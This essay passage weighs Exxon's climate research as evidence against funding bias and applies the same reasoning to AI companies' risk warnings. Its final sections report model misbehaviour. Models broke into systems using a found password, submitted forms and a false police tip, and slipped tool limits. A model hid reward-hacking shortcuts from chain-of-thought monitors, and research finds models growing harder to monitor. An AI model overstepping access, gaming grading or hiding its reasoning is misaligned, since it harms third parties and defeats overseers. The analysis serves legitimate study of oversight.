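The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so even odds now rise to only 60 per cent instead of 80. A one-in-four chance of copying is enough to cause more than half of that drop, lowering the result to 68 per cent.

Counting several projections does not necessarily help. Exxon's 12 in-house projections came from three models. If the three were fully independent, their ratios would multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and even odds would rise to more than 98 per cent. But suppose there is a one-in-two chance that all three inherited the same academic answer. The probability that all three agree is then

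0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.756 if the consensus tracks the evidence,

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.504 if funding made it.

The ratio is still 1.5, as it was for a single model. Each further agreement is some evidence that the consensus is sound, but also evidence of copying. With these figures, the probability of copying rises from 67 per cent after one agreement to 79 per cent after three.

Nobody can measure the chance that Exxon's team took its answer from earlier research, and that chance differs from one result to another. It is 100 per cent for the climate sensitivity in the planners' 1982 chart, because they used 3°C as an input. It is lower for the modellers' test of Reginald Newell's theory that evaporation would limit the warming, because the team could have reported that he was right.

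### What kind of independence matters

Philosophers of science call a result robust if different ways of checking it agree. Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, warn that using different materials, assumptions or theories is not enough to make lines of evidence independent in the way robustness requires. For example, Hoffert and Flannery's 1985 model treated the oceans quite differently from most general circulation models of the time, but Hoffert and Flannery still had to choose a climate sensitivity, and they knew the academic estimates. *The epistemic value of independent lies* goes further and rejects an argument for trusting results on which several models agree, because the argument needs a statistical independence that is not feasible for models.

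Another approach is to ask what each new check could rule out. In *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, Schupbach argues that statistical independence does not capture the kind of diversity that matters. In a later paper, *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, he proposes instead that a new check is usefully different from the old ones roughly when it could eliminate a rival explanation of their agreement. Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that this account has limits when the checks are themselves models.

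Schupbach's approach suits the Exxon case because the funding claim is a rival explanation of the agreement among academics. Exxon's team did not depend on federal grants for its modelling, so its agreement helps rule out grants as the cause of the result. Its agreement cannot rule out a shared mistake, because the team had the same training as academics and used the same climate sensitivity. Temperature measurements can rule out such a mistake because they do not depend on any estimate of climate sensitivity.

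Staley (2004), in *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, distinguishes the strength of evidence from how secure we are in treating it as evidence. Exxon's agreement mostly adds security, and much less new evidence about the atmosphere. The academic studies are good evidence of warming only if the researchers were not adjusting their results to please funders, and Exxon's record makes that assumption safer.

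### The objection that they were all colleagues

The best reply to the argument is that Exxon's scientists belonged to the same profession as the academics. They learned the same methods, attended the same workshops and needed academics to review their papers. Although Exxon paid their salaries, their reputations depended on their peers. If the team had reported a climate sensitivity of 1°C in 1982, it would have had to defend the figure to an audience that mostly believed the value was 3°C.

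All of this is true, but it weakens the claim that funding drives consensus. Exxon controlled its scientists' pay, promotion and permission to publish. If professional norms prevailed despite that control, funders do not dictate results. A federal agency has less control over a professor's working life than Exxon had over Flannery's, so it is hard to see why the agency could dictate results when Exxon could not.

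The main warming estimates came before most of the federal money for climate research. This counts against one reply that a defender of the funding claim could make, which is that agencies paid for most academic climate research, their preferences decided which beliefs became respectable, and Exxon's recruits absorbed those beliefs before they joined the company. Plass's estimate of 3.6°C dates from 1956, and Manabe and Wetherald's 2.36°C from the 1960s. Federal spending on the subject grew from $14 million in 1980 to over $2 billion a year by 2015, when Wojick and Michaels wrote. If money pushed the estimates up, they should have risen with the budget, yet the central estimate was 3°C in both 1979 and 2021.

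An estimate might also stay the same for four decades because scientists have become attached to it. Exxon's scientists could have shared that error with other scientists without anyone paying for it, so Exxon's agreement cannot rule it out.

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller distinguishes agreement for reasons that have nothing to do with the truth, such as protecting experts' status, from sincere agreement among experts who have all been misled by the same prejudice or evidence. His example of the first kind is a 1956 report by leading American geneticists, who hid serious disagreements about safe doses of radiation. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty.

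Exxon's private papers are good evidence that the academics weren't putting up a front like the geneticists'. Exxon's scientists knew the academics well, and if the academics had been hiding serious doubts about whether carbon dioxide would warm the planet, those scientists would have had good reason to tell their managers. Cohen did tell his managers about the dissenters, but their objections were already public. The papers are much weaker evidence against the possibility that the academics were sincerely mistaken.

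Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus when the people who agree share standards of evidence, draw on varied lines of evidence that point the same way, and are socially diverse. By this test, the training that Exxon's scientists shared with academics is partly a strength, because if they had used their own standards, it would have been hard to tell whether the two groups agreed about anything. Exxon added some diversity as an employer with different interests, but it hired from the same universities.

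### The reassuring result that never appeared

If Exxon's modellers had found that carbon dioxide would hardly warm the planet, the result would have been very valuable to the company, at least from the end of the 1980s. No such result has appeared. Supran and colleagues report that company scientists never suggested, in the documents they examined, that human-caused warming would not occur.

Exxon's leaders had good opportunities to cite a low warming estimate from the company's own laboratory, which would have served the company better than the complaints they made about climate models and the IPCC. In 1997 Lee Raymond, the chief executive, told an oil congress in Beijing that climate models were "notoriously inaccurate". As evidence, he said that projected warming by 2100 had fallen from 2–5°C in the 1990 models to 1–3°C in the 1996 models. Inside Climate News notes that he did not explain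 where these numbers came from. In the early 2000s, according to an article in the U.S. Congress hearing record, the company complained in a position paper about the IPCC's "all-too-apparent bias" towards playing down uncertainty. In a 2005 television interview, Raymond said that many other scientists disagreed with the IPCC and the National Academy of Sciences.

Exxon's lawyers had a similar opportunity. In the 2020 affidavit, Anderson listed passages from seven Exxon documents that he said contradicted Massachusetts's account. The passages stress uncertainty, the time available and society's ability to adapt, but none gives a lower estimate of warming than the consensus. The closest is a remark in the intern Steve Knisely's 1979 study that the sun and volcanoes might affect the climate as much as carbon dioxide does. Anderson was answering the state's quotations, so he had no particular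 reason to cite other documents. But he did not even list the planners' range of 1.3 to 3.1°C, which is in one of his exhibits.

That range is the most reassuring result from inside the company, and it still implies that carbon dioxide warms the planet. Exxon could also have adopted outside results, such as the 0.25°C mentioned in its 1980 forecast, or Newell's. In a 1982 presentation listed by Inside Climate News, Callegari explained to colleagues why the team rejected Newell's conclusions.

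Exxon's silence is weaker evidence than a document would be. Exxon's Raymond Campion had warned the American Petroleum Institute that people would not believe a reassuring study from the oil industry, so the company might have decided that such a study was not worth publishing. A defender of Michaels could add that journals would have rejected it. However, Exxon could still have presented its findings in an advertisement or a speech.

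Two of the company's scientists, Flannery and Cohen, did change their minds. By the early 1990s Flannery had become a prominent critic of the science he had once worked on. In a 1999 paper he noted how carefully the IPCC had worded its 1995 finding of a human influence on the climate, and wrote that "the jury is still out". He was criticising other people's confidence and did not offer a new, lower projection. His view changed when the company's did, so his employer may well have influenced what he emphasised. Cohen's history fits the funding claim less well. He wrote in 2008 that he had been "well convinced" of the IPCC's case while still at Exxon, and found it "flimsy" only when he looked at the research more closely.

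### Agreement and accuracy

The calculations so far have compared only two explanations, that the consensus tracks the evidence and that funding produced it. A third is that the consensus is a shared error. Suppose, again with invented figures, that all three are equally likely at first. An Exxon team trained by academics would probably make the same error, so assume it would agree with probability 0.8 whether the consensus was sound or a shared error. Under that assumption, the team's agreement can't help distinguish between those two explanations.

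| Explanation of the consensus | At first | After Exxon agrees | After the temperatures match |
|---|---|---|---|
| It tracks the evidence | 33% | 44% | 74% |
| Funding made it | 33% | 11% | 5% |
| It is a shared error | 33% | 44% | 21% |

Exxon's agreement makes the funding explanation much less likely, but it makes shared error more likely, because shared error gains part of the probability that funding loses. Later temperatures, rather than Exxon's agreement, distinguish a sound consensus from a mistaken one. The last column assumes that these temperatures would match the projections with probability 0.7 if the consensus tracks the evidence and 0.2 under either of the other explanations.

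We don't need Exxon to test whether climate projections were accurate. Academic and government projections had almost the same average accuracy as Exxon's, and anyone can compare them with measured temperatures. A critic who distrusts the temperature records can turn to Berkeley Earth's reanalysis, which was also independent of Exxon. But a projection's accuracy does not show why scientists believed it, and Exxon's record provides evidence about their motives.

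A projection can also be accurate by luck. Miller gives the example of a broken watch that happens to show the right time, and the planners' 1982 chart was a little like that watch. Relying on the whole set of projections is therefore safer than relying on any single famous chart.

### Verdicts on the four versions

The record is strongest against the claim that climate scientists invent their results for money. If that were true, Exxon's scientists would have had to repeat invented results to their own managers, in confidence and at their employer's expense, and temperatures would then have had to match those results by chance. A few individuals could still have been dishonest, but that would not explain the consensus. The more careful proponents of the view that funding drives consensus do not rely on fabrication. Wojick and Michaels write that bias from funding "need not be dishonest,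 and often is not".

The evidence also counts against the claim that scientists exaggerate the warming, though less strongly. A large exaggeration should have left a gap between the academics' projections and both Exxon's projections and the measured temperatures, but neither gap appeared. An exaggeration of up to about a fifth is harder to exclude, and a few decades of temperatures don't determine the climate sensitivity precisely. Exxon's record therefore gives little reason to reject a sensitivity of 2.5°C in favor of 3°C, but anyone who argues for less than 1°C has to explain why the company's own team rejected the best case for it.

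Exxon's record barely tests the claim that funding steers which questions scientists study. Wojick and Michaels examined the federal climate programme's 2010 budget and found that it concentrated on the carbon cycle, the water cycle, the composition of the atmosphere and harmful impacts. They saw this as a sign of bias because it left little room for research on the sun. Exxon also chose to study the carbon cycle, and eventually paid for the work itself, but it chose the subject partly because the government had made it a priority. Its choice is therefore only weak evidence that the subject was important for reasons other than federal policy.

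Exxon's scientists and outside scientists could have made the same mistake, and their agreement is almost no evidence against that. The warming since then does rule out a large mistake about how much the planet warms over several decades. Both groups could still be wrong about something that takes longer to show, such as how much the planet will have warmed once the oceans have adjusted.

### Impacts, costs and policy

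These verdicts are all about temperature. Exxon's papers also discuss the effects of warming, but mostly by summarising other people's work. In their 1980 forecast, Henry Shaw and P. P. McCall wrote that the American Midwest would become drier, and that if the West Antarctic ice sheet melted, the sea could rise by about 5 metres and flood much of the East Coast, including Florida. The melting might take from hundreds of years to a thousand. They also reported that a workshop sponsored by the Department of Energy and a scientific society thought people could adapt. Some of the measures the workshop had examined would cost no more than a few per cent of national income in the mid-21st century.

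Exxon had no models of crops, ice sheets or economies, so it could not check academic estimates of the damage from warming. If those estimates were wrong, Exxon's scientists would have repeated the error. The hopeful passages also suited the company, so they lack the added credibility of findings against its interest. In 1984 Shaw told an internal conference that the general consensus was that society had "sufficient time to technologically adapt". That may have been an honest summary, but an oil company had no reason to resist it.

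Policy also depends on judgements that temperature records cannot settle. Exxon's 1982 primer accepted an estimate of 3°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and concluded that changing the world's energy use would be premature because it would harm economies. An environmental group could have used the same projection to call for immediate cuts. The two would have disagreed about how to weigh present costs against later damage, and how long it is safe to wait when that damage may be irreversible.

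The funding claim could be true of estimates of the harm from warming even if it is false of temperature projections. Wojick and Michaels suggest looking for bias in the models behind the social cost of carbon, the US government's dollar estimate of the harm done by emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide. That estimate depends on assumptions about economic growth and about how much future harm should count today, and Exxon's projections don't test either assumption.

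## Do AI companies gain or lose by reporting danger?

Exxon's history has begun to appear in arguments about artificial intelligence. In September 2026 Robinson Meyer, the executive editor of the climate news site Heatmap News, used it to introduce a column about Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. *Climate Is Looming Over the AI Existential Risk Conversation* begins with an unnamed firm whose products dominate the American economy and have the backing of a Republican president. One of its researchers decides that the products could lead to catastrophe and tries to warn the executives. The description fits both Exxon and Anthropic, and Meyer then recalls James Black's warning to Exxon's managers in the late 1970s.

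Anthropic's warnings resemble Exxon's, but Exxon's scientists gave theirs in private, and the company later ran advertisements casting doubt on climate science. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives his warnings in public. He puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Exxon's projections are more credible because the company would have preferred a different answer. Anthropic's warnings deserve the same credit only if reporting danger hurts its business, and many people think it helps.

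### Whose money, and what it bought

Some critics blame philanthropists. Effective altruism encourages people to give where they expect their money to do the most good, and several of the movement's richest donors have spent heavily on preventing an AI catastrophe. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued in *Wired* in 2022 that billionaires including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried had built up a field devoted to this risk rather than to the harms AI was already doing. A year later, Brendan Bordelon of *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz and his wife fund, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

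Others blame the companies themselves. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", that is, of frightening lawmakers to get rules that suited it. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, makes a milder charge and calls safety part of the company's brand identity. The State of AI, a news site, argues that talk of extinction did Anthropic almost no harm for years and set it apart from competitors.

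People often run the philanthropy claim and the marketing claim together, but they lead to different expectations.

| | If philanthropists bought the concern | If companies are advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Do the people who give the warnings believe them? | Mostly yes | Mostly no |
| Who gives them? | People with ties to the donors | Companies with something to sell |
| What happens when a warning becomes expensive? | They keep giving it | They soften or drop it |
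| What do they say in private? | Much the same as in public | Less than in public |

Both claims could be partly true, since a marketing department can use a colleague's sincere fears. But proof that the staff are sincere would weaken only the marketing claim, because they could still all have picked up the same mistake from the same funders.

### What a warning can earn

Learning that petrol warms the planet doesn't make people buy more of it, but an AI model's dangerous capabilities are often also its selling points. A model that can find weaknesses in any computer system threatens hospitals, and banks will pay to use it. When a company warns that its model is dangerously capable, it also advertises the model's abilities to customers.

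Candour may also help companies recruit, because many AI researchers are worried and some will work only for a company that admits the problem. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a set of spoof warnings to investors, includes a warning that employees might leave if the company stopped them from scaring everyone on social media.

The case for regulatory capture is weaker than it sounds. Lansing's main example is that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed the much weaker SB 53. A company that frightened lawmakers to get heavy rules would be unlikely to oppose the heavier bill, though after SB 1047 was amended, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The strictest duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million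 a year, so they don't burden the start-ups that a large company might want to hold back.

Amodei now wants rules that go further than SB 53, including compulsory testing, independent evaluators working inside the companies, and a power to block models whose capabilities pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. These rules would bind Anthropic early, because it trains some of the most capable models. They could still help Anthropic if they kept the companies behind it from catching up.

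Anthropic's warnings about AI evidently did not stop investors from buying its shares. The company raised a record $81.3 billion in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, notes that the shares rose on a day when American stock indexes hit seven-month lows. Nobody can tell, though, what the shares would have sold for without the warnings.

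### What a warning can cost

Before selling shares to the public, an American company must publish a prospectus that lists the risks to its business. In its filing, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and about 94 of the roughly 300 pages covered risks of every kind. The State of AI argues that talk of extinction began to carry consequences for those making it with this filing, because the company's officers and directors had to sign it.

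Investors can sue a company that left out an important risk, but they have much less to complain about if it listed too many, so lawyers tend to include everything. The length of a risk section is therefore a poor guide to candour. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and is not known as a threat to humanity, used 50,400.

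Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who takes the risk of extinction seriously, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly in its prospectus and tried to sound like a normal company. This milder warning counts both for and against the marketing claim. Anthropic softened its warning when it had shares to sell, as we would expect if the warning had been a pose. But softening it makes sense only if the company thought danger would put investors off, in which case it was not using danger to attract them.

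The specific admissions in Anthropic's prospectus are more damaging than the general ones. The company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic also told investors that its ability to measure whether its models behave as intended may decline. Customers who give a model access to their files would rather hear the opposite. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals of their own, but that reassurance suits the company, and the admissions around it do not make it more credible.

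Reporting danger can also hurt a company politically. Anthropic warned investors that its views on safety could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts or visa decisions, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had some reason to expect this. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but a month later an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's labeling of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. However, Anthropic lost that business because it refused a customer, not because it reported a danger.

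The clearest penalty came in October, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered marketing as well as security. The companies had disclosed several of the incidents themselves, so their disclosures helped to bring about the inquiry.

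However, companies also face legal penalties for failing to report danger. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The week before, the Trump administration had announced that all AI companies must report incidents immediately. If a company has to report an incident or face a penalty, its report no longer shows that it was willing to hurt its own interests to be honest.

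### "Not a marketing stunt"

Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining, the largest stage of building a model, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In September 2026 he resigned and published a post accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt". *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026) quotes both remarks. Andrew Revkin, who had reported on the Global Climate Coalition's primer in 2009, shared the post with his readers in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026).

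Coxon's actions are better evidence than his words, since anyone taking part in a stunt would deny it. He left a company that was about to sell shares and urged researchers at other AI companies to consider leaving too, which is hard to explain as an attempt to promote his employer.

Two managers still working at Anthropic then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He also said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was speaking for himself, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) includes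 both statements. A company might boast that its product is dangerous, but it gains nothing by adding that it has no plan for controlling the product. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the affair could complicate the stock offering.

Michaels's argument about grants applies to some of these witnesses. Hubinger and Marks run safety teams, and greater danger strengthens their case for staff and computing power. The NASA department heads in Michaels's imaginary hearing were in the same position. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, and his warning was a reason to do less of that work. That makes him the better witness, although his resignation shows only that he believed what he wrote.

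Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, believed the researchers were sincere and was appalled. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport), he argues that the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, an AI agent with hacking tools and few safeguards that runs for days without supervision. He doubts such agents could become superintelligent but expects them to do harm. He thinks the companies could stop developing them with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue". Since they continue, he concludes they are acting "outside market interest", probably because they believe superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it.

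If Newport is right, the marketing claim is wrong, and the researchers sincerely share a mistaken belief. But his point about revenue is doubtful. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI models build better AI models, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Agents that work for long periods without supervision are central to such a plan. If Anthropic's future income depends on them, its staff do not help the business by saying that nobody knows how to control what comes next.

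### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that pretraining will now start in January at the earliest.

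Accepting a real loss is better evidence of belief than issuing a warning. Before Anthropic's public offering, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted that analysts might dismiss the company as slow and too safe if OpenAI released a stronger model. But Anthropic's shares jumped on the news that it was delaying its next model, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Although share prices move for many reasons, there is no sign here that investors punished the company for the delay.

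If the marketing claim were true, we would expect a cheap gesture that pleases investors. But the delay may have been expensive, since a rival can win a lot of customers in six weeks. A sincere company might also make only a small gesture if it thought stopping alone was useless. Amodei wrote that a full pause was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only along with the rest of the industry, so the company did slightly more than it had led investors to expect. The delay is weak evidence that the company was sincere.

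### The same donors and the same friends

The testimony of Coxon, Hubinger and Marks makes it hard to believe the fear is invented. The philanthropy claim could still be true, because it allows for sincere belief, and the history of both companies gives it some support.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, then headed by Holden Karnofsky, gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. Three of the billionaires Gebru had named were among Anthropic's first backers. Tallinn led the first round of investment, worth $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. Bankman-Fried led the next, worth $580 million, before his cryptocurrency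 exchange collapsed in fraud. Karnofsky went to work for Anthropic in 2025.

Anthropic's first two funding rounds supplied only half of one per cent of the $141 billion that Mowshowitz says it has raised. But early money matters disproportionately, because it helps determine who can start a company. Exxon sold oil for decades before its scientists studied carbon dioxide, whereas Anthropic's founders were already worried about AI when they set up the company. According to Mowshowitz, they will largely control it indefinitely through a special class of share. When Anthropic's researchers report danger, they are therefore confirming what their employers already believed.

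Worry about AI also seems to be greater at companies closer to effective altruism. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes, while OpenAI's had "not deeply internalized" them. By then, OpenAI's ties to the movement had loosened. In November 2023 its board, which included two members with links to effective altruism, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days and both members left. This pattern fits the claim that philanthropic funding drives the worry, but it would also appear if funding had changed nobody's opinion, because worried researchers prefer to work for a company that shares their worry.

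There is some evidence on the other side. The idea is much older than the donors. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control. Nolan also cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of it. Most researchers in the field have never depended on effective altruists for money. But AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had received grants from Open Philanthropy, and only about 17 per cent of the researchers it contacted replied, so those who worried about the subject may have been overrepresented.

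### Looking for an Exxon

The best test would be a company that earns a lot from AI, owes nothing to the safety movement and has publicly played down the danger. Among large American developers, Meta comes closest. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until 2025, called the idea that AI threatens humanity "complete B.S.". In 2025 the company set up a fund to support state politicians who favour light regulation. For years it let anyone download its Llama models, so a finding that such models were dangerous would have undermined its strategy.

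Meta's statements about AI danger are cautious but limited. In February 2025 it published a policy saying it would stop developing a model if it could not control a critical risk, such as help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. That July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would need to be careful about which models it released openly. Keeping a model closed also keeps it from competitors, so caution about open release was not clearly against Meta's interest.

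In July 2026 more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, signed a letter calling for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. According to Nolan, they included senior researchers at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Meta signatories contradicted the position their employer had lobbied for. In this they resemble Roger Cohen, who told Exxon's science office that a draft reply to a senior executive might be too reassuring. But Meta had hired many researchers from OpenAI the year before, just as Exxon had hired from universities, so the signatories may have held these views before they joined.

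Chinese developers are further from the donors. DeepSeek, one of the best known, grew out of a hedge fund. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, its researchers acknowledged that users could trick its R1 model into producing dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives. That November one of them, Chen Deli, told a conference that he was optimistic about the technology but expected it to harm society, mainly by taking people's jobs. Neither statement warned of extinction. But DeepSeek's staff also have to consider what their government wants to hear. They read the same papers and build on the same methods as American researchers, so they could easily make the same mistakes.

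A general warning from Anthropic that AI could end humanity is barely a finding against interest, because it fits the founders' beliefs, appeals to the people the company wants to hire and advertises the power of its models. The same warning from OpenAI is slightly better evidence because OpenAI has weaker ties to the donors, but it sells the same kind of product. A warning from Google falls between these two and one from Meta, since Google earns most of its money from advertising, though Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, now part of Google. When any of these companies reports that a particular model broke into a real system or that a safeguard failed, it gives customers reason to leave and regulators reason to investigate. Such reports deserve more of the credit that Exxon's projections earned, at least when they are voluntary.

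If Meta or DeepSeek published research showing that its own models were likely to escape human control, that would be the closest match to what Exxon's scientists reported. The absence of such a result means little unless the company has seriously looked for one. The agreement between Exxon's projections and those of academic scientists was informative because Exxon had paid people to study how the climate would change.

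## Could AI companies' internal risk research serve as similar evidence?

Frontier AI companies do pay people to look for danger in their own models, and they publish a good deal of what those people find. Much of it appears in system cards, the reports on tests and risks that accompany new models. Exxon's history suggests four questions to ask of any such finding:

1. Was it costly to the company that reported it?
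2. Did the company reach it independently of the people it agrees with?
3. Did somebody record it before anyone knew the outcome?
4. Was it precise enough to score?

Cost and independence help show why researchers said something, and a date and a number let readers check whether they were right. Three findings that AI companies published in the autumn of 2026 show how hard it is to get all four at once.

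### Claude on real websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, during tests and while company staff were using it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, or got round the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. In response, the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

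In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

These admissions went against Anthropic's interests, like the ones in its prospectus, but it is less clear how voluntary they were. Anthropic had briefed the White House and notified every agency involved, and any of them could have made the matter public. The Trump administration also demanded immediate incident reports at about the same time. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal, which suits the company. Readers can't easily check this because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some of the detail, partly because the organisations asked it to and partly to avoid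 exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Anthropic also decided for itself where to look and what counted as an incident, and an earlier search had missed a case. In July the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did, and found three of the four break-ins mentioned in its prospectus. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed some transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and found the fourth case.

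The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases and no others as serious. This search was far more thorough, but it relied on Claude to recognise misbehaviour by other versions of Claude, and a blind spot they shared would have affected the result. The four cases also aren't independent of one another. All of them happened in tests built by the same partner, which had told Claude it had no internet access when, because of a set-up mistake, it did. This makes them weaker evidence than four independent cases would be. The same is true of Exxon's 12 in-house projections, which came from three models.

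The October report describes things that had already happened, so unlike a projection, it can't be right or wrong about the future. It is closer to a witness statement. The police in Philadelphia could at least confirm part of it.

### Google's training error

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it, or have another model read it, to check whether the model is doing what they asked. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally penalized the chain of thought for taking shortcuts. A shortcut here is a way of earning a good grade without doing the task properly.

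The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Someone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have thought the model's behaviour had improved.

Google admitted to a mistake in training its most important product, which is mildly embarrassing. But it did so to explain why it does not normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, so the admission also makes the company look careful. The admission appeared beside a reassuring result, that Gemini 4 Argon had not sabotaged safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training the model had tried to game its grading. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a reassuring finding that is more valuable to the company, "no significant end-to-end acceleration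 of AI R&D". If AI were greatly speeding up the development of its own successors, regulators would have a strong reason to step in. The finding may well be correct, but it needs more outside support than the training error does.

The training error is more independent evidence. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it wrote about cheating less but kept cheating. Google later saw the same pattern in a different model by accident. Unlike a planned experiment, an accident can't have been designed to give the expected answer. But Google's staff knew of the earlier result when they chose what to measure after the error.

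OpenAI's researchers had warned developers against this kind of penalty more than a year before Google's account appeared, and Google's results matched their warning. They had predicted the direction of the change, but not that the figure would rise to 36.4 per cent. That figure also comes from a single training run, which gives little idea of how much it would vary in another, and no outsider can repeat the run to find out.

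### Reasoning that models do not write down

Reading a model's reasoning is useful only if the model needs to write it. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and 14 colleagues studied how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how far they can control what their written reasoning contains. Either ability could undermine the method.

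They found that models solve more without writing as their base models improve. A base model is what comes out of pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and researchers measure its quality by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ].

Here N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in a test passage, and each p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A model that always assigns the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Companies work to lower perplexity because doing so generally makes their models more capable. If lowering it also improves reasoning that the models don't write out, companies can't easily make their models more capable without also improving that reasoning.

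Some changes to a model's architecture had a similar effect. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and training on text from other models could both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues call both abilities imperfect stand-ins for what they want to know, but conclude that together they indicate models "will become harder to monitor" as developers scale them up.

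This conclusion is inconvenient for OpenAI, which describes its ability to monitor models as a core pillar of its arguments that they are safe, and which has relied partly on their written reasoning. But saying nothing would also have had drawbacks, because the subject was already in the news. Two months earlier, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that safety researchers thought OpenAI's Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text.

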